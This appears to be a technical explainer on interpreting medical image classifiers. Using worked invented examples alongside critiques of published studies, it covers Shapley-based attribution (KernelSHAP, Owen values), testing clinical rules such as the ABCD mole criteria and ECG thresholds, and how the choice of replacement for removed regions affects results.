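On held-out slides, blurring generally mattered more for ductal than for lobular cancer. The most important structures for the ductal type included the nuclei of the duct lining, cancerous cells and tumour tissue, which fit the criteria pathologists use. However, tumour tissue contains cancerous cells, and those cells contain nuclei, so blurring one category blurs part of the others. The high scores may partly reflect the same evidence counted several times. The scores for lobular cancer may be low because its cells tend to be scattered,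 so blurring destroys less of the pattern, or because the classifier learned to label a slide lobular when ductal signs are missing.

### When two regions matter together

The three single-removal scores for the invented film add up to 2.4, but the logit is only 1.8. Explaining the difference requires four more runs, which complete the set of possible combinations:

| Units present | Logit |
|---|---|
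| None | 0 |
| H | 0.6 |
| L | 0.2 |
| E | 0.4 |
| H and L | 1.4 |
| H and E | 1.0 |
| L and E | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.8 |

The logit of 0 when no regions are present depends on the replacement value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods, because it determines what "absent" means. If regions were instead replaced using the blank image from the earlier SHAP example, whose logit was −1.2, the same film would have different scores.

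On its own the heart adds 0.6 and the lungs add 0.2, but together they add 1.4, which is 0.6 more than the sum of the two. This extra 0.6 is their interaction:

*v*(HL) − *v*(H) − *v*(L) + *v*(none) = 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6

An interaction like this could arise if the network measured the heart's size relative to the surrounding lungs, but the number alone is not enough to conclude that it does. Removing either the heart or the lungs destroys the whole interaction, so single removal counts the 0.6 twice, and the scores add up to 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

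Removing one region at a time can understate the importance of regions that carry redundant evidence. Suppose a network can recognise a disease equally well from either of two brain areas and gives a logit of 1 whenever at least one is visible. Removing either area alone doesn't change the logit, so both score 0, even though hiding both would eliminate the prediction.

The Shapley value deals with both problems by averaging over every order in which the units could be added. Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP. For the invented film there are six orders:

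| Order of adding | Heart adds | Lungs add | Everything else adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, L, E | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| H, E, L | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| E, H, L | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| L, H, E | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L, E, H | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| E, L, H | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.9** | **0.5** | **0.4** |

The heart adds 0.6 if the lungs are still missing and 1.2 if they are already there. The difference of 0.6 is the interaction between them, and it counts toward whichever is added second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets half of the interaction. The heart's value is therefore 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and that of the lungs is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. "Everything else" interacts with neither and keeps its 0.4. The three values add up to 1.8. In the example with two redundant brain areas, each would receive 0.5 instead of 0.

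For *M* units, the same average can be written without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [*s*! (*M* − *s* − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every combination *S* that leaves out unit *i*, and *s* is the number of units in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the units in which exactly the units of *S* come before *i*. With three units, the fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty or has two units, and 1/6 when *S* has one. The heart's value is therefore 0.6/3 + 1.2/6 + 0.6/6 + 1.2/3 = 0.9.

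Lundberg and Lee justify using Shapley values by showing that they are the only scores that meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features.

The heart's Shapley value of 0.9 is easy to misread because no single experiment produces it. Hiding the heart on the complete film lowers the logit by 1.2, and showing the heart alone raises it by 0.6. A clinician who wants to know how much the logit would drop without the heart needs the single-removal score of 1.2, because the Shapley value divides the prediction among all the units.

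### Estimating Shapley values with KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of units, so their cost grows much faster than that of single removal.

| Units | Runs for single removal | Runs for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 51 | about 1,000,000,000,000,000 |

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, turns the calculation into a regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear model *g*(*S*), which predicts the logit of a combination by adding the scores of the units present to a constant. The method chooses the scores that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ *w*(*S*) × [*v*(*S*) − *g*(*S*)]², over the combinations it has run. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) sets out how the choice of weights determines what the scores mean. The following weights produce Shapley values:

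*w*(*S*) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* units from *M*. With nine organs, a combination of one organ has a weight of 0.111 and a combination of four has a weight of 0.003. Nearly empty and nearly complete images get the largest weights because they come closest to showing the effect of adding one unit to an empty image or removing it from a complete one. For the empty and the complete image, the formula divides by zero, which makes the weight infinite and forces the model to match both exactly. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that software can use a very large number instead, such as one million.

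In the invented case, the other six combinations all have a weight of 1/3. The heart alone gives 0.6, and removing it from the complete film lowers the output by 1.2, so the regression's best fit for the heart is the average, 0.9. For the lungs, the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, and for everything else both observations are 0.4. These scores already add up to the required 1.8, so they are the solution, and they equal the Shapley values.

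The linear model still gets some combinations wrong. It predicts 0.9 for the heart alone, where the network gives 0.6, and 0.5 for the lungs alone, where the network gives 0.2. A single score per unit cannot represent an interaction, so someone who sees only 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 cannot tell that the heart and the lungs interact in the network.

When there are too many combinations to run, KernelSHAP samples some and fits the same regression to those. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), the regression returns exact Shapley values if it uses every combination, and simulations by Lundberg and Lee show that it can come close with far fewer. One reason is that each run helps estimate every unit's score, whereas an older sampling method estimated each score separately. LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb, so its scores do not generally equal Shapley values and may not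 add up to the output.

A researcher has to choose how many combinations of regions to test. Brioso and colleagues increased the number for their CT scans while checking, among other things, whether the scores had stopped changing and whether the fitted model predicted the results for unseen combinations. They settled on 1,000 combinations for whole organs and 2,000 for smaller blocks. A scan with nine organs has only 512 combinations, so running each one once would have given exact values with about half as many runs.

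### Sharing credit among organs first

Shapley values depend on how finely the researcher divides the anatomy. Suppose a different network gives a logit of 1.2 only when it can see the left heart border, the right heart border and the lungs, and 0 otherwise. Whichever region is added last raises the logit by the full 1.2, and each region is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. The heart therefore gets 0.8 in total and the lungs get 0.4. If the researcher treated the heart as a single region, the heart and the lungs would each get 0.6.

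Owen values remove this effect by sharing credit among groups first and then within each group. They average only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. In this example the lungs either come first or last, never between the two heart borders. The lungs come last in half of those orders and receive 0.6, and the two borders share the other 0.6, or 0.3 each. For *K* groups, with *m* units in the group that contains unit *i*, the formula is:

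φᵢ = Σ Σ 1 / [*K* × C(*K* − 1, *t*)] × 1 / [*m* × C(*m* − 1, *s*)] × [*v*(*T*, *S* and *i*) − *v*(*T* and *S*)]

*T* is a set of *t* complete groups other than *i*'s own, and *S* is a set of *s* other units from *i*'s own group. The two sums run over all such sets.

Restricting the orders also saves computing time. Zhou and colleagues give the example of 50 features in two large groups, each with five smaller groups of five features. They say this takes 4,096 runs, compared with 2⁵⁰ for ordinary Shapley values. Counting every permitted combination for all 50 features gives at most 10,240 runs, still a tiny fraction of 2⁵⁰.

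O-Shap finds segments by tracing edges and then merges neighbouring segments that produce similar model outputs, rather than using anatomical groups. On an MRI scan of a brain tumour, its scores were concentrated on the tumour, while ordinary SHAP's were scattered across the brain. This example is an illustration, not a measured result. In measured tests on everyday photographs, O-Shap overlapped better than SHAP with the outlines of objects (0.34 against 0.28) but worse with boxes drawn around them (0.47 against 0.61). The Owen formula works with any groups fixed in advance, so a radiologist could use an organ and its parts as the groups.

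### Computing costs and regions of interest

A classifier that reads a single radiograph can complete eight runs in almost no time. Three-dimensional scans take much longer because the network has to process many overlapping patches for every combination of organs.

Brioso and colleagues reduced the computation in two ways. First, the user marks the part of the network's output that needs explaining, such as one group of lymph nodes. Because the network works in patches, only a limited region of the scan can affect that part, so the software draws a box around that region and removes units only inside it. Second, the software stores the network's output for each patch of the original scan and reuses it whenever a combination of removed units leaves that patch unchanged. The network labels every voxel and has no single logit, so the researchers had to define one number to explain. One option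 was the Dice score between the original and altered outputs.

| Units | Combinations run | Patches reused | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs (about 9) | 1,000 | 32% | 1 h 2 min |
| Blocks cut along organ borders (several hundred) | 2,000 | 30% | 2 h 3 min |
| Regular blocks (several hundred) | 2,000 | 15% | 2 h 32 min |

Removing nine organs one at a time would take well under a minute, at about 3.6 seconds per run. The method that takes an extra hour accounts for interactions between organs when dividing credit among them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the question.

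*XAI-CLIP* (Alzubaidi, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) also limits the search to regions of interest. It uses a model trained on images and text to locate the organs on a CT or MRI slice, then applies occlusion, LIME or RISE only there to explain MedSAM, a network that outlines organs. For occlusion, it moves a 64 × 64 pixel square in steps of 32 pixels and skips positions that do not touch an organ. This cut the time per slice from 401 to 151 seconds on one computer and from 308.5 to 94.4 seconds on another.

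Other figures in the same comparison are harder to accept. The design is supposed to skip 75–95% of the positions, but computation fell by only 13%. For RISE, the time on the second computer rose from 533 to 803 seconds, which Alzubaidi and colleagues list as a gain of 33.6%. They also report that the Dice score for occlusion improved from 0.68 to 0.99. That score compares MedSAM's output before and during occlusion, so it rises automatically when the software disturbs less of the image and does not show that the explanations became more accurate.

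The box that Brioso and colleagues use leaves out only input that cannot affect the result. *XAI-CLIP* never tests pixels outside the organs, although they can influence MedSAM's output because MedSAM processes a whole slice at once. A classifier of chest radiographs also uses the whole film. In the invented case, keeping "everything else" as a unit adds one run for single removal and doubles the number of combinations for Shapley values, but without it the 0.4 that comes from outside the heart and lungs would not be measured.

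## How can a clinical rule be tested on a model?

Hiding the heart in the invented film lowers the logit from 1.8 to 0.6, but it removes the heart's width, brightness and outline at once. The clinical rule concerns only the width, and the score for the whole region cannot show whether the network uses the width.

A rule test changes only the image property that the rule mentions. For the invented film, software would shrink the heart from 14.0 to 11.5 cm, keep its brightness and texture, and fill the uncovered strip with lung. The chest stays 27.5 cm wide, so the cardiothoracic ratio falls from 0.51 to 0.42. If the logit then drops to −1.0, lowering the probability of "enlarged heart" from 0.86 to 0.27, the network depends on heart size. If the logit barely changes, to 1.7 (a probability of 0.85), the network is using something else in the heart region.

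Shrinking the heart in several steps can also show whether the network has a threshold. These are the logits that three invented networks might give:

| Heart width | Ratio | Network that uses size gradually | Network with a cut-off near 0.50 | Network that ignores size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0 cm | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 13.5 cm | 0.49 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| 12.5 cm | 0.45 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.7 |
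| 11.5 cm | 0.42 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.7 |

A single large edit is not enough to distinguish the first two networks, since both end at −1.0. The sentence "the ratio is above the threshold of 0.50" accurately describes only the second. It is partly right for the first, which responds to heart size but does not treat 0.50 as a threshold.

### The ABCD rule for moles

Dermatologists' ABCD rule suits this kind of test because each letter stands for a property that software can edit. In the everyday version, a mole is suspicious if it is asymmetrical, has an irregular border, varies in colour or has a diameter above 6 mm. In the version for moles examined through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, B instead stands for a pigment pattern that stops abruptly at the edge, and D for the number of different structures inside the mole. Dermatologists using this version score the four criteria separately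 and add the scores.

*Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI* (Stieler, Rabe and Bauer, 2021) combines the dermatoscopic version of the ABCD rule with LIME. It explains a MobileNet, a small convolutional network that classified photographs as melanoma or nevus, a harmless mole. Instead of hiding superpixels, the method edits the lesion's border and colour, using a segmentation mask to confine the edits to the lesion. It does not test asymmetry or structure.

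| Property | Edit meant to look more like melanoma | Edit meant to look more like a nevus |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Blur the edge of the lesion | Draw a sharp line around the lesion |
| Colour | Add see-through patches in shades of brown | Tint the whole lesion one colour |

They also rotated and shifted the whole image, which should not change the diagnosis. For each kind of edit, they made 50 versions in each direction, from slight to extreme, and plotted the network's probability for the correct class against the strength of the edit. They read the results off these plots and did not report the weights that LIME would normally fit.

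The paper shows the results for four lesions, two that the network classified correctly with high confidence and two that it narrowly got wrong. In this table "as expected" means that the probability moved in the direction the researchers had predicted:

| Lesion | Blurred edge | Sharp line | Added colours | Single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus, correct (0.97) | As expected | Opposite | As expected | No change |
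| Melanoma, correct (0.97) | As expected | As expected | As expected | As expected |
| Nevus, called melanoma (0.50) | As expected | Not as expected | As expected on average | As expected |
| Melanoma, called nevus (0.54) | Opposite | As expected | As expected on average | As expected |

The colour edits gave more consistent results. For the misclassified nevus, added colours lowered the probability of the correct class to 0.32 on average, although some individual versions raised it. For the first nevus, a uniform tint did not change the network's probability. Stieler and colleagues had predicted a rise but still counted this as agreement. The probability was already 97%, so it could hardly rise further.

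The border results are harder to interpret because the researchers' predictions conflict with the dermatoscopic rule. That rule treats an abrupt edge as a warning sign, but the researchers drew a sharp edge to make a lesion look harmless and blurred the edge to make it look malignant. Their predictions fit the everyday rule better, since some descriptions of it include blurred borders. For the first nevus, the sharp line lowered the probability of "nevus". This fits the dermatoscopic rule, but the researchers had to record it as a failed prediction.

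But blurring also lowered it. Since two opposite edits had the same effect, the network may be reacting to an artificial-looking edge. Rotating and shifting the image cannot rule this out, because neither leaves a drawn line or a blurred band. A better control would be an equally artificial edit with no medical meaning, such as the same line drawn on the healthy skin beside the mole.

Rotation and shift exposed another problem. They barely affected the first nevus, where the average probability fell by 0.035 under rotation and 0.007 under shift, but for the two misclassified lesions the probability changed without any pattern. If moving the picture changes the probability that much, a change after a colour edit is weak evidence that colour matters. Stieler and colleagues see these erratic changes as useful in themselves, because a doctor can tell from them that the prediction is unstable.

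The four lesions cannot show how often the network follows the rule, because the researchers picked examples in which at least one edit reversed the predicted class. They also tested only one deliberately untuned network, which recognised 144 of 216 melanomas in its test set. The study contributes a design in which researchers state the rule as a direction of change before running the model and include edits that should have no effect.

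### Waves and intervals in an ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually through 12 channels called leads. Each heartbeat produces a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex, and a T wave. Cardiologists define many diagnoses by measurements of these waves, and software has extracted the measurements for years, so the ECG is well suited to comparing a neural network with clinical rules.

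Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, did so for two convolutional networks trained on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. They chose one rule for each of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Rule |
|---|---|
| Complete left bundle branch block (delayed activation of the left ventricle) | QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (enlarged left heart muscle) | S wave in lead V1 plus R wave in lead V5 above 3.5 millivolts |
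| Earlier heart attack | Abnormal Q waves, by three criteria |

Wagner and colleagues first checked which attribution methods could be trusted on an ECG. They trained networks to predict the height of one wave, such as the P wave. A good attribution map should then be strongest around that wave. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all put most of their scores on the R peak, the top of the QRS complex, even when the network was predicting the height of the P or T wave. Only the plain gradient method passed in all six experiments. The test is slightly unfair, as they acknowledge, because a network might use the R peak to find its place within the beat.

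They then averaged the plain gradient maps of the 100 most confident predictions for each diagnosis. For bundle branch block, the scores concentrated on lead V1, where cardiologists also look. The maps could not show whether the width of the QRS complex mattered, because a wide complex and a tall one occupy the same place in the recording, much as a wide heart and a dense heart do on a radiograph.

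To test the width itself, they used a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). For each rule, it works as follows:

1. Collect ECGs that meet the rule, such as those with a QRS complex above 120 milliseconds, and random ECGs that do not.
2. Feed both groups through the network and record the activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, then stands for "wide QRS complex".
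4. For each ECG with the diagnosis, calculate whether a small step in the direction *v* would raise the network's output for that diagnosis.

The TCAV score is the share of ECGs for which it would:

TCAV = (number of ECGs with ∇*h*(*a*) · *v* > 0) / (number of ECGs)

Here *a* stands for the activations and *h* for the output as a function of *a*. A score near 1 means the concept supports the diagnosis, a score near 0 means it counts against the diagnosis, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Wagner and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten directions for each of ten trained copies of a network. They interpreted a result only if the linear classifier was more than 70% accurate and the 100 scores varied little and were not close to 0.5.

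All three rules passed in every layer tested, in both networks. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q waves also counted against the "normal" label. The rule for an enlarged left ventricle did not consistently count against it, which makes sense because many healthy people meet that rule. The procedure can also be run on concepts that are not medical rules. Being female consistently supported "normal", probably because a larger share of women than men in the collection had normal ECGs.

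This is stronger evidence than a map because it tests the width of the complex, not only its location. It is still not a test of the rule, because no ECG was altered. People with a wide QRS complex also differ from others in other ways, such as the shape of the complex and the heart disease that caused it, and the direction *v* may capture any of these. A direct test would stretch the QRS complex of one recording from 100 to 130 milliseconds and rerun the network.

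Other researchers compare attribution scores with the features that cardiologists use. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, mention a study that did this with SHAP and LIME for conduction disorders, which are faults in how the electrical signal spreads through the heart. The study found strong agreement, and also some informative features that were not on the cardiologists' list. Such agreement supports plausibility, but whether it is also evidence of faithfulness depends on the method. The rules for conduction disorders mostly concern the QRS complex. Three of the four methods that Wagner and colleagues checked favour the QRS complex whatever the network is doing, so they would agree with cardiologists even if the network relied on other features.

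Getnet and colleagues used integrated gradients, which add up a network's gradients along a path from a reference signal to the real one. Their network inferred from a wearable ECG whether a person was exerting themselves. They used the person's resting ECG as the reference, aligned it with the beats under study, and summed the scores within each phase of the heartbeat. The P and T waves scored highest. A cardiologist can interpret "the T wave mattered" more easily than scores for thousands of time points, but it doesn't show whether the wave's height, width or timing made the difference.

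### Criteria computed beside the classifier

Many systems described as giving clinical explanations are never tested this way. They measure the clinical criteria with separate software and display them next to the network's prediction. These criteria describe the patient, but they explain the prediction only if something links them to the network.

Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, built a system of this kind for skin lesions. A network called EfficientNet V2 classifies the photograph. Separately, software outlines the lesion and measures it:

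- **Asymmetry:** the part of the lesion that does not overlap with its own reflection, with a warning above 0.3.
- **Border:** an irregularity score based on the outline, with a warning above 0.4.
- **Colour:** the number of colours that each cover more than 5% of the lesion, with a warning above three.
- **Diameter:** the greatest extent of the lesion, with a warning above 114 pixels.

Two warnings mean medium risk and three mean high risk. The system also calculates concept scores similar to TCAV, which indicate whether a property supports the network's prediction (positive) or opposes it (negative). The paper shows both outputs for two lesions, and they disagree:

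| | Melanoma, classified correctly | Nevus, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the criteria | Colour, diameter | Colour, diameter |
| Concept score for many colours | −0.74 | +0.53 |
| Concept score for large diameter | +5.32 | +2.29 |
| Concept score for asymmetry | −2.77 | −1.43 |

Both lesions have the same warning signs under the criteria, but the network confidently told them apart, so it must have used something else. One of the melanoma's warning signs is its several colours, but according to the concept score, the network treated them as evidence against melanoma. A doctor who read only the criteria would conclude that colour supported the diagnosis.

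The concept scores are not fully reliable either. Ilyosbekov defines them as a share of inputs, which should lie between 0 and 1, so values such as +5.32 must measure something else. The colour count may also be too sensitive, because the software always sorts a lesion's pixels into six colour groups and both lesions scored the maximum of six. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network follows clinical logic.

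Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, went a step further by bringing the criteria into training. Their software computes scores for asymmetry, border and colour. The asymmetry score, for instance, compares the lesion with its mirror image:

*A* = Σ |*I*(*x*, *y*) − *I*ₘ(*x*, *y*)| / Σ *M*(*x*, *y*)

Here *I* is the image, *I*ₘ its mirror image and *M* the lesion mask, which is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside. The researchers then trained small networks to give each photograph and its clinical scores similar internal representations. After training, the similarity was around 0.8 for matching pairs and around 0 for mismatched ones. They trained the final classifier on the photographs' representations, and a language model turned the scores and some matching phrases into a written report.

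The training makes it likely that the classifier receives information about asymmetry, but the classifier may still ignore it. One test would be to replace half of a mole with the mirror image of the other half, so that the asymmetry score falls to zero, and rerun the classifier. Zheng and colleagues instead asked three dermatologists to rate the reports, which scored 4.6 out of 5 for the interpretability of the AI's decision-making. These ratings measure plausibility, so they cannot show whether severe asymmetry was the reason for the diagnosis.

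The criteria can also change the explanation directly. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains image classifiers through sketches, estimates the ABCD features of skin lesions with simple image processing and uses them to adjust a Grad-CAM map. The adjusted map tends to match the rule because the rule helped to make it, so the match is weak evidence that the classifier follows the rule.

Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, describe a report that does include information from the network. The network sorts brain MRI scans into healthy, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia, a group of dementias that mainly affects the front and sides of the brain. Software divides the brain into 100 regions and takes three measurements of each, namely its volume, the thickness of its cortex and the density of the network's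 attribution scores there. It then compares each measurement with what it would expect in a healthy person of the same age and sex, with the same brain size and on a scanner of the same strength:

*w* = (observed − expected) / (standard deviation among healthy people)

If a region's expected volume is 3.5 millilitres, the standard deviation among healthy people is 0.4 and the patient's volume is 2.5, the score is (2.5 − 3.5) / 0.4 = −2.5. The report lists a region only if every applicable measurement is abnormal by more than two standard deviations. An average deviation of 2 to 3 counts as mild, 3 to 4 as moderate and more than 4 as strong. If many neighbouring regions qualify, the report lists the larger structure that contains them instead. For one patient with mild cognitive impairment, this shortened a list of five entries to the left temporal lobe and a nearby fluid-filled space, the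 left inferior lateral ventricle.

Because the network's scores are one of the conditions, the report does not name regions that the network ignored, as far as the attribution method can tell. But because of the other conditions, it also leaves out regions of normal volume and thickness, even if the network relied on them. Someone checking for a shortcut would want to see those regions. Singh and colleagues state that their method does not capture the network's entire decision-making process. The four radiologists they interviewed preferred the text to heatmaps because it resembled their own reports.

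*A General Model for Retinal Segmentation and Quantification* (2026) introduces RetSAM, which outlines the structures and lesions in a fundus photograph and converts them into more than 30 measurements. These include the number and size of lesions, the complexity of the vessel network, and the cup-to-disc ratio, which compares the hollow in the optic disc with the whole disc and tends to rise in glaucoma. The measurements describe the eye and don't explain any classifier, but they could help test whether a classifier follows a clinical rule. For example, a researcher could enlarge the cup in a photograph, measure the new ratio with RetSAM, and see whether a glaucoma classifier responded.

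### Rules mined from a network's activations

Algorithms can also extract if-then rules from the network itself. In *A novel explainable AI framework for medical image classification*, Ullah, Guzmán-Aroca and colleagues (2025) present a method called SVIS-RULEX. They trained a MobileNet on each of five image collections and summarised the activations of one of its last layers with 26 statistics, such as the mean, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the entropy (how unpredictable they are). They then trained two rule-based models on these statistics, a decision tree, which splits cases by a series of thresholds, and RuleFit, which extracts many short rules from an ensemble of trees and combines a selection of them in a weighted sum.

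| Images | Best accuracy, decision tree | Best accuracy, RuleFit |
|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs (COVID-19 and other findings) | 88.9% | 87.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Brain MRI | 90.8% | 92.5% |
| Lung and colon tissue | 94.1% | 87.4% |

Like anchors, these rules have thresholds that resemble clinical cut-offs, but here even the terms have no clinical meaning. For the chest radiographs, the most informative statistics were the harmonic mean, the skewness and the coefficient of variation of the activations. A rule might be "if the skewness is above 1.2, predict COVID-19" (an invented threshold), but a radiologist cannot look for that skewness on the film. For the tissue images, the top statistic was the correlation between each activation and the next one in the list. The order of units in the layer is arbitrary, so retraining the network would probably change what that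 statistic measures.

Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics may not be interpretable on their own and present them as a structured description of the network's activity. The accuracy figures compare the rules' answers with the correct diagnosis, so they do not show how well the rules explain the network. That should be judged by how often the rules and the network give the same answer, including when the network is wrong. The brain MRI figures also rest on very little data, since the 2,400 images are altered copies of only 23 originals.

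SVIS-RULEX mines its rules from the network's own activations, but a clinician cannot check their terms against the image. A clinician can check the measurements in a clinical rule, but they may not be what the network uses. Editing the image can test whether the network uses a measurement, without access to the activations.

### Edits that change two properties at once

A rule test works only if the edit changes one property, which is difficult. Shrinking the heart also enlarges the visible lung, moves the left border towards the spine and squeezes the heart's texture into a smaller area. If the logit falls, any of these changes could be the reason. The mole edits have the same problem. Adding coloured patches to one side of a lesion also makes it less symmetrical, and drawing a line around it adds a new structure as well as sharpening the border.

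ECG edits have to account for how parts of the recording depend on one another. Wagner and colleagues point out that only two of the six limb leads are independent and that the other four are combinations of those two. Raising the R wave in a single limb lead would create an ECG that no heart could produce, and the network might respond to that inconsistency. Widening the QRS complex also delays the T wave unless the software shortens the interval between them, which changes a second measurement.

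The simplest safeguard is to measure and report every relevant property before and after the edit. A sham edit also helps. In the invented case, software could shrink the heart and then stretch it back to 14.0 cm, which restores the width but leaves the traces of editing. If the sham edit lowers the logit from 1.8 to 1.6 and the real one lowers it to −1.0, editing alone accounts for only 0.2 of the 2.8 drop.

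Some properties change together by definition, but a second edit can separate their effects. Shrinking the heart reduces both its width and the cardiothoracic ratio, which are different clinical criteria. If software instead shrinks the whole chest in proportion, the heart becomes 11.5 cm wide and the chest 22.6 cm, so the ratio stays at 0.51. The logit should then stay near 1.8 if the network uses the ratio, or drop towards −1.0 if it uses the heart's width.

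Changing two properties together can also be the purpose of the test. Stieler and colleagues argue that the ABCD criteria can be studied one by one because dermatologists score them one by one, and they left combined edits to later work. A network need not treat them separately, however. Suppose an invented classifier gives a nevus a melanoma logit of −2.0:

| Edit | Melanoma logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
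| None | −2.0 | |
| Added colours | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Irregular border | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Both | 1.5 | +3.5 |

When the two properties are edited separately, the network seems to hardly use either criterion. Editing both reverses the diagnosis, and 3.0 of the total change of 3.5 comes from the interaction between the edits. With four criteria there are only 16 combinations of edited and unedited properties, so a researcher could test all of them and calculate a Shapley value for each criterion, as for the heart and the lungs.

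## What should replace a removed region?

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so removing the heart from the invented film means replacing its pixel values with other numbers. If those numbers are all zero, the film has a black, heart-shaped gap unlike anything in the network's training data. The network's response to such an out-of-distribution input is hard to predict. The logit may fall because the heart is missing or because the network reacts to the gap.

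Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much replacing pixels can reduce a network's accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of a large set of everyday photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

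Blacking out patches can also push a model towards particular labels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first. When they ran LIME with eight replacement colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours little more than random selections would.

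### What each replacement assumes

| Replacement | What the software does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another constant | Sets every removed pixel to one value | The network treats that value as "no information" |
| Mean intensity | Uses the average of the image or the dataset | An average grey is neutral |
| Air density (CT) | Sets the region to the value of air | Air can stand in for missing tissue |
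| Histogram sampling | Draws each pixel at random from the image's own intensities | The right mix of intensities is enough, without any structure |
| Blur | Smooths the region | The evidence lies in fine detail |
| Neighbouring pixels | Estimates each pixel from those around it and adds noise | The region continues its surroundings |
| Inpainting | Has a generative model draw new tissue | The new tissue is realistic and no longer contains the evidence |
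| Attention masking | Makes a transformer ignore the removed patches | The network copes with missing patches |

Black is a poor replacement value for radiographs because it already represents air. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the heart in the invented film averages 0.7 and the lungs 0.2. Replacing each region with black changes the heart's average by 0.7 and the lungs' by only 0.2, which favours the heart in any comparison. A grey of 0.45 would change both averages by 0.25.

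A region filled with black can even look like the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, which can appear on an X-ray as a missing lung boundary. The problem is worse for integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's gradients by the difference between the pixel and a reference image. If the reference image is black, a black diseased area gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it.

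Filling a region with mean intensity has a similar weakness. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer that attends to annotations in the corners of chest radiographs. Covering the annotations with mean grey raised attention to the lungs 7.8-fold, but also raised attention to the corner, because a uniform grey patch stands out there. When the researchers filled the corner with realistic texture instead, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose only 1.34-fold on average, which suggests the grey patch had caused much of the earlier rise.

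Brioso and colleagues replaced organs in CT scans with −1024 Hounsfield units, a value equivalent to air. They chose this value because scans already contain it outside the body and it adds no false dense tissue, but they acknowledge that it may create out-of-distribution images. Lungs are mostly air, so the replacement changes them much less than it changes a spleen. The deletion test used the same value as the explanation method, so an organ that ranked high only because its air-filled gap disturbed the network would also pass the test for that reason.

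Blurring works well for small structures such as cell nuclei, but it would hardly remove an enlarged heart, since a blurred heart is still a wide, bright shadow.

Attention masking removes a region without requiring replacement pixel values. Because a vision transformer processes an image as patches, software can leave some of them out of the calculation. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the transformer usually kept its prediction or moved to a related label, even with large parts of the photograph missing. The method works only on transformers, and it removes whole square patches. With 20 patches across a film 35 cm wide, each patch covers 1.75 cm, so the removed area cannot follow the heart's border closely.

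### How the replacement changes a ranking of methods

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured the effect of the replacement using breast MRI. The study used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. A transformer classified each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study covers seven saliency methods, which produce attribution maps, and compares replacements for the five that explain a particular class.

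The deletion test removed 5% of the patches at a time and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. A control test removed patches in random order.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's own minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
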